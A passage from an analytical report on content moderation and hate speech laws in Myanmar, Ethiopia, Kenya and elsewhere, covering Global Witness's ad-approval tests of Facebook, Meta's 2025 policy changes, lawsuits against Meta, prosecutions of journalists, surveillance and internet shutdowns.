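| Kenya: ethnic calls to violence | Swahili | 10 | 10 |
| Kenya: ethnic calls to violence | English | 10 | 10, after corrections |
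| Norway: hate speech and disinformation | Norwegian and English | 12 | 12 |
| United States: death threats against election workers | English | 10 | 9 |
| United States: death threats against election workers | Spanish | 10 | 6 |

The texts were chosen to be easy to detect. None used coded language, and several openly called for members of an ethnic group to be killed. The Burmese texts came from the UN mission's work, so the worst of them had been on record for more than three years. According to Global Witness' *'Now is the time to kill'*, people had already reported the Ethiopian texts to Facebook as posts, and seven of the twelve were no longer on the platform. A program that only compared new advertisements with texts the company had already removed should have caught some of them.

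Facebook at first rejected the English advertisements in Kenya, but for breaking its policy on grammar and profanity. Global Witness corrected the grammar, took out the swear words and left in the calls to violence, and Facebook approved all ten. The check had responded to the wording and missed the calls to violence, a weakness that Sabadin and colleagues also found in open systems. Rosie Sharpe of Global Witness told APC, a network of digital rights groups, that she had expected Facebook to accept the Swahili advertisements and reject the English ones. A shortage of training data in African languages cannot explain why Facebook approved the English advertisements.

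Meta objected to some of these tests as a very small sample. The objection matters less than it seems, because the results were so one-sided. Suppose that the check caught a fraction *r* of such advertisements. The chance that it would miss *n* in a row is

(1 − r)^n

The chance of missing all of the first 12 Amharic advertisements falls to 5 percent when the detection rate *r* is about 22 percent. So if the texts were typical, the true rate was probably below 22 percent. With the Burmese, the Swahili and the other two Amharic advertisements, there were 32 misses in a row, which lowers the limit to about 9 percent. The calculation treats each advertisement as a separate trial of the same system, which is only roughly true because one group chose the texts and submitted them in batches.

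Global Witness's test measured only missed violations, because every text it submitted in Burmese, Amharic and Swahili broke the rules. A program that rejected every advertisement in Amharic would have passed. To measure false alarms as well, the group would have had to add harmless texts that resemble the hateful ones, such as a news report of a threat or an appeal that quotes a slur to condemn it, and count how many the company rejected. Without these, a company could pass the next test by lowering its threshold for removal until it removed a great deal of ordinary speech.

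It is also uncertain how far the result applies to ordinary posts. Facebook says that it holds advertisements to a stricter standard, from which Global Witness infers that it must miss even more hatred in posts. But seven of the twelve Ethiopian texts had disappeared from Facebook as posts after people reported them, while the check on advertisements let all twelve through. Users therefore probably caught some content that the automatic check missed. The Ethiopian advertisements were also pictures of text on a plain background, so the software had to read Amharic letters in an image before judging the words. People do post such pictures, but the software may have failed to read the text rather than to classify it.

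Meta's fullest answer concerned Ethiopia. A spokesperson said that the advertisements should not have been approved, that the company had added staff with local knowledge and improved its detection in Amharic, and that "both machines and people make mistakes". The company also pointed out that it can review an advertisement again after it goes live. Global Witness never let one go live, so it could not test this. A week later, Global Witness submitted the other two Amharic texts, and Facebook approved both within hours.

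In Kenya, too, Meta heard about the test, published an account of its preparations for the 2022 election, and then approved two more advertisements, in Swahili and English. According to APC, Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission gave Facebook seven days to deal with hate speech or be suspended in the country. Ministers said they would not block it, and Facebook stayed online.

Global Witness concluded that Meta puts more effort into the United States, where it rejected some of the advertisements, than into the other countries. The comparison is weak because the American tests used different texts, with death threats in one and false claims about voting in the other. Global Witness is also not neutral. Its *Courts Push Back On Meta's Legal Strategy* states that it is an interested party in the Ethiopian lawsuit in Kenya, which relies on the Amharic test. The results are still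 useful because Meta did not dispute the approvals and the method is open. Anyone could repeat the tests, although Meta banned the accounts that Global Witness had used.

### Waiting for someone to complain

Until January 2025, Meta's software searched for violations of all its rules. On 7 January, Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, announced that it would now search only for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. For less severe violations, Meta would wait until someone reported a post. It would also require more confidence before removing anything, and would stop most demotions of posts that its software only suspected of breaking a rule.

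Kaplan gave false alarms as the reason. Meta was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and he estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, acknowledged in his own announcement that the company would "catch less bad stuff", as usually happens with a higher threshold.

The effect of the change on a country at war depends on how Meta classifies severity. Kaplan did not name incitement among his examples, though a direct call to kill is presumably severe by any standard. Much dangerous speech is less direct, such as a rumour that a neighbouring group is planning an attack, or a remark that compares the group to vermin. Meta could classify such posts as less severe, and would then not look for them.

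In the third quarter of 2018, Facebook's software found about 40,000 of the 64,000 pieces of hate speech on which the company acted in Myanmar. Without that software, Facebook would have acted on those 40,000 only if users had reported them, and in a closed group where everyone agrees, it is possible that nobody would. The demotions that Kaplan wanted to end resemble those Facebook introduced in Myanmar in 2018, when it began showing suspect posts to fewer people while the posts waited for review. He did not say whether countries in crisis would keep that protection.

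In May 2025 Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half, and that the prevalence of most kinds of bad content had barely changed worldwide. These results support Meta's case in the United States, where it made most of the changes. They are weak evidence about Ethiopia, because worldwide prevalence barely reflects what happens in a small country. In April 2025 the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and asked it to examine their effect on human rights, especially in places in crisis. The end of professional fact-checking applied at first only to the United States, so it did not directly stop work such as PesaCheck's in Kenya.

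New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) reports that hate speech of the kind that preceded the 2017 killings in Myanmar is surging in Southeast Asian countries where Rohingya refugees now live, while social media companies have stepped back from moderation. The Myanmar Internet Project, a civil society group, warned the platforms in *Ahead of the ICJ Judgement* (2026) against repeating their earlier failures. Gathimba writes that the 2022 truce that ended the Tigray war has collapsed. A new war there would test a moderation system that relies more on users' reports than it did during the last war, even though rival groups in Ethiopia organise mass reporting against each other.

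It is hard to say how many people now read the reports. The EU's Digital Services Act requires Meta to publish the number of its reviewers for each official EU language, but no such law covers Amharic, Tigrinya or Burmese. The last firm figure for Myanmar is 99 reviewers in 2018. For Ethiopia, the contractor Sama reviewed Facebook posts in Nairobi until March 2023, according to Meta's statement to a Kenyan court. Former moderators there have sued over their dismissal and working conditions. Capital News' *Court postpones ruling in two cases against Meta* (2026) reported in February that the judge had postponed his rulings again.

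### Suing Meta

The Nairobi office also matters to a court case over the Tigray war. On 14 December 2022 Abrham Meareg, the professor's son, petitioned Kenya's High Court together with Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan group that brings constitutional cases. Tekle is an Ethiopian legal adviser at Amnesty whom Facebook users had falsely called a TPLF agent. The petitioners allege that Meta's ranking spread hatred during the war. Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder* lists demands including a formal apology, changes to the ranking program and a fund for victims. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reports that the claimants want two funds worth £1.8 billion in total, one for victims of ordinary posts and one for victims of sponsored posts.

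Meta argued that a Kenyan court could not hear a case against a company not registered in Kenya, and that Facebook's terms of service require such disputes to be heard in the United States. On 3 April 2025 the High Court ruled that it could hear the case, because Facebook posts were being reviewed in Nairobi when the petitioners filed. The ruling gives victims in other countries a possible route to court. It also gives companies a reason to keep reviewers out of countries where someone might sue them, although monitors want reviewers close to the people whose posts they read.

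The judge also found the questions important enough to be heard by several judges, and sent the case to the Chief Justice to appoint them. Meta asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International (2025). The next hearing, on whether the petitioners could add new evidence, was set for 12 November 2026. Gathimba argues that the Kenyan government, which wants outsourcing jobs, has in effect taken Meta's side. Almost four years after the petition, no court has examined whether its claims about the ranking program are true.

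The Rohingya refugees have had less success in court in the United States. Two women, suing anonymously, brought a class action for at least $150 billion under product liability law, which holds manufacturers responsible for defective goods. They alleged that Facebook was defective because it used likes and comments to reward users for extreme posts, spread those posts, and did not let people report them in Burmese.

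On 28 April 2026 three appeal judges dismissed the claim, citing Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that stops courts from treating an internet company as the publisher of what its users write. The same court had already held that matching users with content is part of publishing, so the judges rejected the complaint about ranking. The plaintiffs had argued that Myanmar's law should apply instead, but their expert could not find any case there against a social media company.

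The complaint about reporting might have had a better chance. In 2025 the same court had allowed a claim against Twitter over faulty reporting tools, since requiring a company to provide a working form need not mean treating it as a publisher. But the Rohingya plaintiffs mentioned the English-only form just once in their opening brief, and the judges ruled that they had given up the argument. Of all the claims in the case, this complaint was closest to the problem that the UN investigators and Amnesty's witnesses described, in which people recognised a dangerous post and could not get the company to act.

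Since the case ended before trial, the judges assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true and did not decide whether Facebook had contributed to the violence. All three wrote or joined separate opinions saying that their court had stretched Section 230 too far. The plaintiffs asked for a rehearing before a larger panel, as MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations* reported in May, and Meta opposed the request in June (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). The Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), an unrelated ruling of 3 November, still cites one of the separate opinions, which suggests that the larger panel had not taken the case by then.

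The genocide judgment does not directly help people with claims against Meta, because the International Court of Justice can rule only on states. Solomon (2026) notes in *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?* that the judgment contains a good deal about how Myanmar used Facebook and almost nothing about the company's responsibility. A trial in Nairobi could go further if the judges ordered Meta to produce its records on the posts about Meareg Amare. The records should show how many people saw the posts, how many of them did so because of Facebook's ranking, what score the Amharic software gave the posts, and when somebody first opened his son's reports.

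## Over-reach: wrongful removals, arrests and surveillance

The lawsuits against Meta concern posts that stayed up, but companies also delete posts that record or condemn violence. Officials have used laws against incitement to jail people who criticised a hospital or an election. A group that flags posts can unintentionally contribute to such harm because it rarely controls what a company or the police do with a flag.

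### Videos of war that disappeared

In August 2017 YouTube began using new software to find extremist videos and soon removed thousands of videos of the war in Syria. Activists and newsrooms had uploaded many of them to document attacks on civilians. The Syrian Archive, which copies such footage for investigators, noticed that whole channels were gone. YouTube restored many of the videos after complaints and admitted that it sometimes made the wrong decision.

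Software has trouble with this material because a militia may post a clip as a boast and a witness may post the same clip as a record, with a different caption. Even a video that an armed group posts to glorify itself can be useful to prosecutors. In August 2017 the ICC issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander accused of executing prisoners, based partly on videos that had circulated on social media. A company that deleted such a video under a reasonable rule might destroy evidence.

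In 2020, Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 posts and videos cited in its own reports and found that 619 (11 percent) were no longer online. Some owners may have deleted their own posts, so the companies probably removed fewer than that. But the check could not include videos that software removed before an investigator saw them, and nobody outside the companies can count those.

A platform can remove a post without destroying it. Facebook kept copies of the Myanmar accounts it closed in 2018, and these later helped UN investigators. But getting access can be slow. The Gambia asked an American court for deleted posts to support its genocide case against Myanmar. In September 2021 a judge ordered Facebook to hand over records, and in December another judge overturned much of that order.

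### Words and dialects that Meta misread

Wrongful removals also happen when software or reviewers misunderstand a language. One of the two Burmese posts that the Oversight Board restored in 2021 discussed how to cut off money to Myanmar's army after the coup. It contained a swear word and a term that can mean either China or the Chinese. Meta took this as an attack on Chinese people, but the Board concluded that the writer meant the Chinese state.

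BSR, the non-profit that had assessed Facebook's role in Myanmar, found similar errors on a larger scale in how Meta handled the fighting between Israel and the Palestinians in May 2021. Its 2022 report concluded that Meta had removed too much in Arabic and too little in Hebrew. The company had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew, and it did not always send Arabic posts to reviewers who knew the dialect. A contractor's employee also blocklisted the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of a mosque in Jerusalem, because an armed group has a similar name. BSR could question Meta's staff and see internal data, so its findings are stronger evidence than users' complaints alone.

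In March 2024 the Oversight Board reported that the Arabic word *shaheed* led to more removals on Meta's platforms than any other word or phrase. *Shaheed* is usually translated as "martyr", but people also use it for bystanders killed in an air raid or an accident. Meta used to remove the word whenever it referred to a person on its list of dangerous individuals. Much like a lexicon, this rule ignored the sense in which the word was used. Meta later agreed to narrow the rule.

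The labels used to train a classifier can create the same bias. Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers trained on common American datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with other tweets. Annotators had marked ordinary expressions in that dialect as rude, and the software reproduced this pattern. Nobody has done a comparable study of dialects in languages such as Oromo or Somali, where annotators from one region may label posts from another.

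### Kenya: one offence for criticism and for incitement

Kenya's hate speech law, the National Cohesion and Integration Act, is limited to ethnic hatred, although section 13 does not always require intent. The Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 gave prosecutors broader offences to charge. Section 22 covered false publications, and section 23 covered false information that caused panic, chaos or violence. Section 27, on cyber harassment, covers communication that "detrimentally affects" the recipient or is "grossly offensive", even if it does not attack a group or call for violence. Parliament defined neither phrase. The offence carries up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to 20 million shillings (about $155,000), according to ARTICLE 19's *Cybercrime provisions on false information are unconstitutional*.

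Police in Mombasa arrested the journalist Peter Maseke Mwita on 31 December 2025 over a message in a WhatsApp news group that linked a local politician to a criminal gang. The Committee to Protect Journalists, a press freedom group, interviewed him for *Kenya court due to rule on cybercrimes law* (2026). He said he had meant to send the message only to a police officer, to ask for comment, and that the police detained him after he refused to name his sources. They held him for seven days, and he has since avoided crime stories. In September 2025 police had held another journalist, Collins Kweyu, overnight because he asked a judge to comment on allegations of corruption. They dropped their investigation of him and made him a witness in their inquiry into the allegations.

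The table lists Mwita's case and four others from 2026.

| Accused | Subject of the case | Offence | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Maseke Mwita, journalist | WhatsApp message linking a politician to a gang | Cyber harassment | Pleaded not guilty, February |
| John Vianney Onyango, Facebook user | Claims that a senator's office had mismanaged relief food | Cyber harassment | On bail, June |
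| "Sharu", TikTok user in Garissa | Video that police say incited religious hostility | Ethnic contempt and cyber harassment | Pleaded not guilty, July |
| Urbanus Kyalo Wambua, county assembly member | Allegedly inciting remarks on TikTok | Cyber harassment | On bail, August |
| Justin Kinyua Mwangi, blogger | Post calling for the president's supporters to be "marked" | Hate speech and ethnic contempt | Arrested, August |

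Onyango's case, which Kamau (2026) reported in *Man Charged Over Facebook Posts Targeting Tom Ojienda in Cyber Harassment Case*, concerns the conduct of a public official. If his claims were false, the senator could sue him. Prosecutors also charged Sharu with cyber harassment, according to allAfrica's *Garissa Tiktok User Charged With Ethnic Contempt, Cyber Harassment* (2026), and Wambua, as Gitonga reported in *Court frees Makueni MCA Wambua on Sh200,000 cash bail*. The number of cyber harassment charges therefore cannot be used to measure incitement. In July prosecutors also charged a student, Hesbon Mauti Thomas, over a TikTok post about President William Ruto. He pleaded not guilty, according to Capital FM's *University Student Charged Over Alleged Offensive TikTok Post Targeting Ruto* (2026).

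These accounts come from defendants, their lawyers and reporters in court, and evidence at trial may change how some of the cases look. The prosecutors' office declined to discuss individual cases with CPJ, but said it evaluates every file independently and guards against abuse of the legal process.

Kenyan judges have removed several vague offences. In February 2026 a High Court judge struck down the colonial-era offence of "creating disturbance" (allAfrica, *High Court Declares 'Creating Disturbance' Law Unconstitutional*, 2026). An earlier panel had abolished a rule that people accused of incitement must prove they meant no harm (The Standard, *Hate talk statute is not lawful, says court*). On 6 March 2026 the Court of Appeal struck down sections 22 and 23 of the cybercrime law, which the judges called "akin to unguided missiles" because they could catch people who had made honest mistakes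 (CPJ, *Kenya court strikes down ‘fake news’ sections of cyber law*, 2026).

According to Nation, the judges also noted that the cohesion act already covered the speech Parliament had wanted to punish. This weakens the argument that a state facing incitement needs a broad offence of spreading false news. But the court upheld section 27, finding its wording clear. Prosecutors brought the later cyber harassment cases in the table after that ruling.

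### Ethiopia: negligence as a crime

Ethiopia's parliament adopted the *Hate Speech and Disinformation Prevention and Suppression Proclamation* (2020) after deadly clashes between ethnic groups. It defines hate speech as speech that deliberately incites hatred, discrimination or attacks against people because of their ethnicity, religion or other identity. Its definition of disinformation is looser, covering falsehoods that are highly likely to cause disturbance, conflict or an attack. A speaker can be guilty merely for not making enough effort to check the claim, so the law could punish somebody who forwarded a false kidnapping rumour in good faith. Negligence is not enough under the Rabat test. The law does exempt political commentary.

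That exemption did not protect Ahmed Awga (legal name Ahmed Abdi Omar), the founder of the Jigjiga Television Network in Ethiopia's Somali Region. In April 2025 he interviewed a man who said his 16-year-old son had died after a police beating. Police arrested Ahmed on 23 April, and in May a court in Jigjiga sentenced him to two years in prison for disinformation and public incitement. Prosecutors accused him of posting that a regional vote was a "so-called election", that officials were holding the population hostage, and that "we have no justice".

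CPJ obtained the charge sheet and the screenshots used as evidence against the Ethiopian journalist Ahmed Awga. The main exhibit was another account's post in which he was only tagged, according to CPJ's *Ethiopian journalist Ahmed Awga sentenced to 2 years in prison* (2025). None of his own posts from the date in the charge sheet seemed to contain the alleged statements. The media outlet VOSS TV separately reached the same conclusion. The regional president, Mustafa Mohammed Omar, denied that anyone was in jail simply for online posts, and said the accused had spread falsehoods about jail conditions and exploited an inmate's death to incite the public. Ahmed left prison on 26 August after his sentence was set aside, in circumstances that CPJ's *Ahmed Abdi Omar* calls unclear.

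A month after Ahmed's conviction, police in the same region arrested Mukhtar Sheikh Mohammed, a freelance journalist, over Facebook posts about local officials, including a complaint that the district hospital lacked equipment. Mukhtar told CPJ that officers threatened him, then promised to drop the case if he signed a statement that he had written the posts. He signed, and the next day a court heard the case in under an hour. The day after that, it sentenced him to two years. According to CPJ's *Mukhtar Sheikh Mohammed*, an appeal court overturned the conviction on 8 July, eleven days later.

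The Somali Region's courts had also jailed a journalist in 2024 for commentary on Facebook, according to CPJ's *Ethiopian journalist Muhiyadin Mohamed Abdullahi sentenced to 2 years in prison* (2024). In the capital, police used the law's broad definitions to investigate critical reporters, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Human Rights Watch's *Ethiopia’s Growing Assault on Independent Media* (2026), published two months after the June election, reports that the authorities are intensifying their attack on media freedom.

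### Two posts under the Rabat test

Ahmed's case would be easy to judge by the Rabat factors even if he had written every word in the charge sheet, but Mwangi's is much harder. According to Capital FM's *Kirinyaga blogger arrested as DCI cracks down on online hate speech* (2026), he wrote that supporters of "Kasongo", a mocking nickname for Ruto, should leave the Mount Kenya region for "Kip meno counties". He reportedly added, "They should be marked and each visited with special warm greetings."

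| Factor | Ahmed Awga, Ethiopia | Justin Mwangi, Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Anger at officials over a death in custody and a regional election | A tense year before an election; killings between Kikuyu and Kalenjin in 2007–08 |
| Speaker | Founder of a television network | Blogger with a sizeable following; no known party office |
| Intent | No sign that he wanted hatred or violence | Disputed; "marked" and "visited" suggest a threat |
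| Content and form | Criticism of officials, with no call to act | A demand to leave and a veiled threat |
| Extent | Public posts; number of readers not reported | Public page; number of readers not reported |
| Likelihood of harm | Low, since the words propose no attack and no target group | Unknown without evidence about his followers |

A statement must meet all six parts of the test to be a crime, and Ahmed's alleged words do not meet the parts on intent, content and likelihood. Attributing the post to the wrong person was a separate failure of ordinary proof.

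Mwangi's post resembles the speech that Umati looked for. Umati gave its highest content score to speech that demanded people move out, and an announcer on the Rwandan station RTLM, like Mwangi, disguised a threat as a greeting. But most of the people Mwangi threatened belong to the same region as his audience, and he singled them out for their politics. Article 20 covers national, racial and religious hatred, and the cohesion act covers ethnic hatred, so prosecutors would need to rely on "Kip meno", which appears to mock the Kalenjin, Ruto's ethnic group. iHub told its readers that speech urging harm to a political group could be dangerous, so a monitor would have been right to flag the post, although a court could still acquit him.

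Even a justified arrest can cause alarm. Rumours that someone had abducted Mwangi spread for hours before the police announced that they were holding him.

### Prosecuting the messenger in Zimbabwe

Zimbabwean prosecutors treated a journalist as responsible for what his guest said. Blessed Mhlanga, of the broadcaster Heart and Soul TV, covered war veterans who called on President Emmerson Mnangagwa to resign. According to CPJ's *Zimbabwe seeks to stifle political debate with jail, threats, legislation* (2025), police arrested him in February 2025 for incitement under the country's 2021 data protection law. He spent 73 days in jail before getting bail, and his trial was still under way a year later. Detection software makes the same mistake when it flags a news report that quotes a call to action.

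In another case, prosecutors accused a councillor from Mnangagwa's own party of urging people on WhatsApp to take to the streets against the president. The magistrate acquitted him in February 2026 without requiring him to present a defence. According to Zimbabwe Lawyers for Human Rights' *ZANU PF Councillor Acquitted after Standing Trial Over Whatsapp-Related Anti-Mnangagwa Rant*, the councillor had argued that the evidence, including a police forensic analyst's, was unreliable. As in Ahmed's case, the question was partly who had written the words. A monitor's screenshot does not prove authorship either, since users can fake accounts, edit images and tag strangers.

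In September 2025, Nigeria's security service charged the activist Omoyele Sowore under a cybercrime law for calling President Bola Tinubu a criminal on X.

### Monitoring tools and files of names

Police can use threat-detection software to find protesters. In 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union published records showing that US police had used Geofeedia, a commercial tool for searching public posts by location, to monitor protests against police killings. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter cut off the company's access to their data. The police did not need to break into any accounts, because the posts were public and the tool they had bought could search everyone's at once.

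Some states go further and use spyware. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported in 2017 that attackers had targeted Ethiopian dissidents abroad with spyware made by the Israeli company Cyberbit, and traced the operation to Ethiopia. In 2025 it examined the phones of Kenyan filmmakers whom police had arrested over a BBC documentary, and found that somebody had installed spyware while the police had the devices. The BBC said the filmmakers had not worked on the documentary. Their lawyer accused officers of lying to a court when they denied installing the spyware, and hearings were continuing in early 2026.

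Kenyan law gives some legal support for such searches. The judges who struck down the false news offences upheld the cybercrime act's powers of search and surveillance, as Tech-ish reported in *Court Strikes Down Kenya’s ‘Fake News’ Laws, But Upholds Police Spying Powers* (2026). The UN project for the 2022 election also gave the state's cohesion commission phones for monitoring WhatsApp groups. Members of a closed group may not expect an official to be reading their messages, and the project's final report describes no limit on how long the commission could keep them.

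Civil society groups also hold sensitive files. Umati's monitors recorded the link and the author's name for each of more than 5,000 statements, about three-quarters of which contained no call to kill, beat or evict. iHub blanked out the names of ethnic groups, parties and politicians in its published reports to avoid spreading the insults, but the underlying forms still contained the authors' names. iHub's research manager had said that the project passed posts to the police or the commission.

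Police may also seize a group's files. In April 2025 Ethiopian police raided the newsroom of Addis Standard, an independent outlet, detained three managers and took away devices, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026). A monitoring project in the same city would be just as exposed. iHub has reported no case in which police used Umati's records against a critic, so this remains a risk rather than a known harm. The risk is greatest for ordinary people. Umati's forms included people who had posted in anger on Facebook, whereas a watchlist of candidates, like the one Code for Africa used in 2022, covers people who have chosen public life.

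### Shutting down the internet

Governments that cut off the internet often say they are stopping incitement. Ethiopia's government cut it off on 30 June 2020, after gunmen killed the Oromo singer Hachalu Hundessa, and kept most of the country offline for about three weeks. Within the first week, police reported more than 160 deaths in the unrest. Mobs killed some of the victims because of their ethnicity or religion, and security forces shot others. The violence evidently did not depend on the internet, though more people might have died if it had stayed on.

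In March 2018 Sri Lanka blocked Facebook and WhatsApp during anti-Muslim riots near Kandy, and the riots subsided. But the government had also declared a state of emergency and sent in the army, so it is hard to tell how much the block contributed.

In a 2015 study, the political scientist Anita Gohdes compared daily records of killings in Syria with nationwide network blackouts and found that government forces killed more people during the blackouts. She argued that the regime had cut the network to support its offensives. In a 2019 study of Indian states, Jan Rydzak found that shutdowns were linked to an increase in violent protest, while their effect on peaceful protest was unclear. He suggested that a peaceful march needs more coordination than a riot, so people who cannot communicate turn to violence more easily.

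Both results have the same weakness as Koo's study of Indian outages, since governments shut down the internet when they expect violence. Fertig's comparison of townships in Myanmar largely avoids this problem, and it showed no fall in armed clashes or attacks on civilians. None of these studies tested the use with the strongest case, which is blocking one service for a few hours during a riot set off by a rumour. But they give governments no reason to expect a long national shutdown to save lives.

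Shutdowns also hide crimes and stop people from calling for help. Ethiopia's Tigray region was largely offline when Eritrean soldiers killed hundreds of civilians in the town of Axum in November 2020. Amnesty International published its investigation three months later.

Blocking individual websites is less forceful but raises the same question of who decides. Kenya amended its cybercrime law in October 2025 to let a state committee order internet providers to block sites and apps without a judge's approval. The High Court struck down that power on 2 July 2026. According to Gichigi's *High Court strikes down State website-blocking powers in Cybercrimes Act* (2026), the judge called prior restraint "the most severe form of censorship" and objected that the law set no standard of evidence. The state had argued that judicial oversight was implied. ARTICLE 19 and Kenyan groups welcomed the decision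 in a joint release, *Court Strikes Down Unconstitutional Provisions of Kenya’s Cybercrimes Amendment Act* (2026).

### The case for acting on speech

The three Ethiopian convictions above, and some of the Kenyan and Zimbabwean cases, come from CPJ, which records jailed journalists but not people rightly convicted of urging others to kill. Its cases show that officials abuse these laws and how, but not what share of all prosecutions is abusive.

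Governments also face real incitement. Ethiopia's parliament passed its hate speech law in response to killings. In *Understanding Ethiopia’s Hate Speech Law, Protecting Freedom of Expression*, Abebe (2024) accepts that containing hate speech is necessary and legitimate but worries about using criminal law to do it. In Kenya, where the violence of 2007 and 2008 gives the authorities reason to act, the cohesion commission warned in July 2026 that hate speech was rising ahead of the 2027 election (allAfrica, *Digital Posts Carry Same Legal Consequences As Public Speeches, NCIC Warns*, 2026).

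APC quotes a survey by Afrobarometer, a polling network, in which 71 percent of Africans said that governments should be able to limit or prohibit the sharing of hate speech, compared with 62 percent who supported a free media. Majorities favoured restrictions in 33 of 34 countries. However, people who support restrictions in principle may not support every prosecution, and Umati's small survey suggests that many people count insults to politicians as hate speech.

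Victims have a stronger complaint. Abrham Meareg reported the posts about his father, and Facebook removed one of them after his father was dead. CIVICUS Monitor, which tracks civic freedoms, reports that women activists in Ethiopia receive threats of acid attacks, gang rape and death. It also describes a worsening crackdown by the state that would have to protect them. *Content Moderation and Local Stakeholders in Kenya* (Kapiyo, 2022), which draws on 31 interviews and other research, lists platform failings that include broken complaint systems, rules that few people could read in their own language, and uneven enforcement. These faults leave threats online and wrongful removals uncorrected. BSR's findings on Arabic and Hebrew show that a company can remove too much and too little at the same time, so the demands of victims and wrongly censored users do not necessarily conflict.

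### Safeguards

Experimental evidence supports giving better information to the people who judge posts. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably written in, the annotators marked fewer African American English tweets as offensive. The US experiment measured labels rather than removals, but a monitoring project could easily repeat it with, for example, notes on a writer's region.

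Human review has a mixed record. Reviewers confirmed the mistaken removal of the Burmese post about the army's money, and in the two Ethiopian cases before the Oversight Board, trained reviewers and specialists disagreed about posts that software had flagged. How well reviewers judge a post depends on their language skills, their local knowledge and the time they have. Companies have published no error rates that would let readers compare countries at war.

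Requiring more confidence before removing a post seems to reduce mistakes, judging by the drop that Meta itself reported in the United States in 2025. But it also leaves a larger number of dangerous posts up. Companies can limit the harm from those posts by adding warning labels or slowing their spread, steps they can reverse.

Appeals have corrected errors, as when YouTube restored Syrian videos and a court freed Mukhtar. They work best for people who know the rules and have help. They are also slow. Ahmed spent four months in custody and Mhlanga more than two. If a warning about violence is removed and later restored on appeal, it will have missed the people who would have seen it that day.

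Preserving deleted material has been useful in Myanmar, where UN investigators relied on it. A company could store removed posts under restricted access and set out in advance which courts and investigators may apply for them. But a government could demand the same records to identify witnesses.

Narrowing a law protects people only from the provisions that are removed or limited. In 2026 Kenyan courts ended three offences and one blocking power, but prosecutors kept using section 27. In September 2026 the police, the prosecutors and the state's cybercrime committee issued a guide to what they must prove for each offence, according to *How Courts Are Narrowing the CMCA’s Reach Against Journalists* (Ngugi, 2026). If the prosecutors publish how many files they reject, it should become clear during the 2027 campaign whether the guide reduces weak cases.

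Nobody has tested aggregated reporting, in which a monitor publishes totals instead of names, or a rule against referring posts to the police. The practical argument for them is that police cannot seize a list of names that a project never made. A monitor who needs to record a speaker's influence can note "local politician" or "account with over 10,000 followers" and discard the name once a second person has checked the score.

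A complete ban on referrals to the police would be hard to defend in a case like Meareg Amare's, where users named him, discussed his ethnicity and urged others to hurry. A project could allow an exception when a named person or place is in immediate danger, warn the target first where possible, and require two people to approve any report to the police. Where the police are part of the danger, as in some of the Ethiopian cases, it may be safe to warn only the target.
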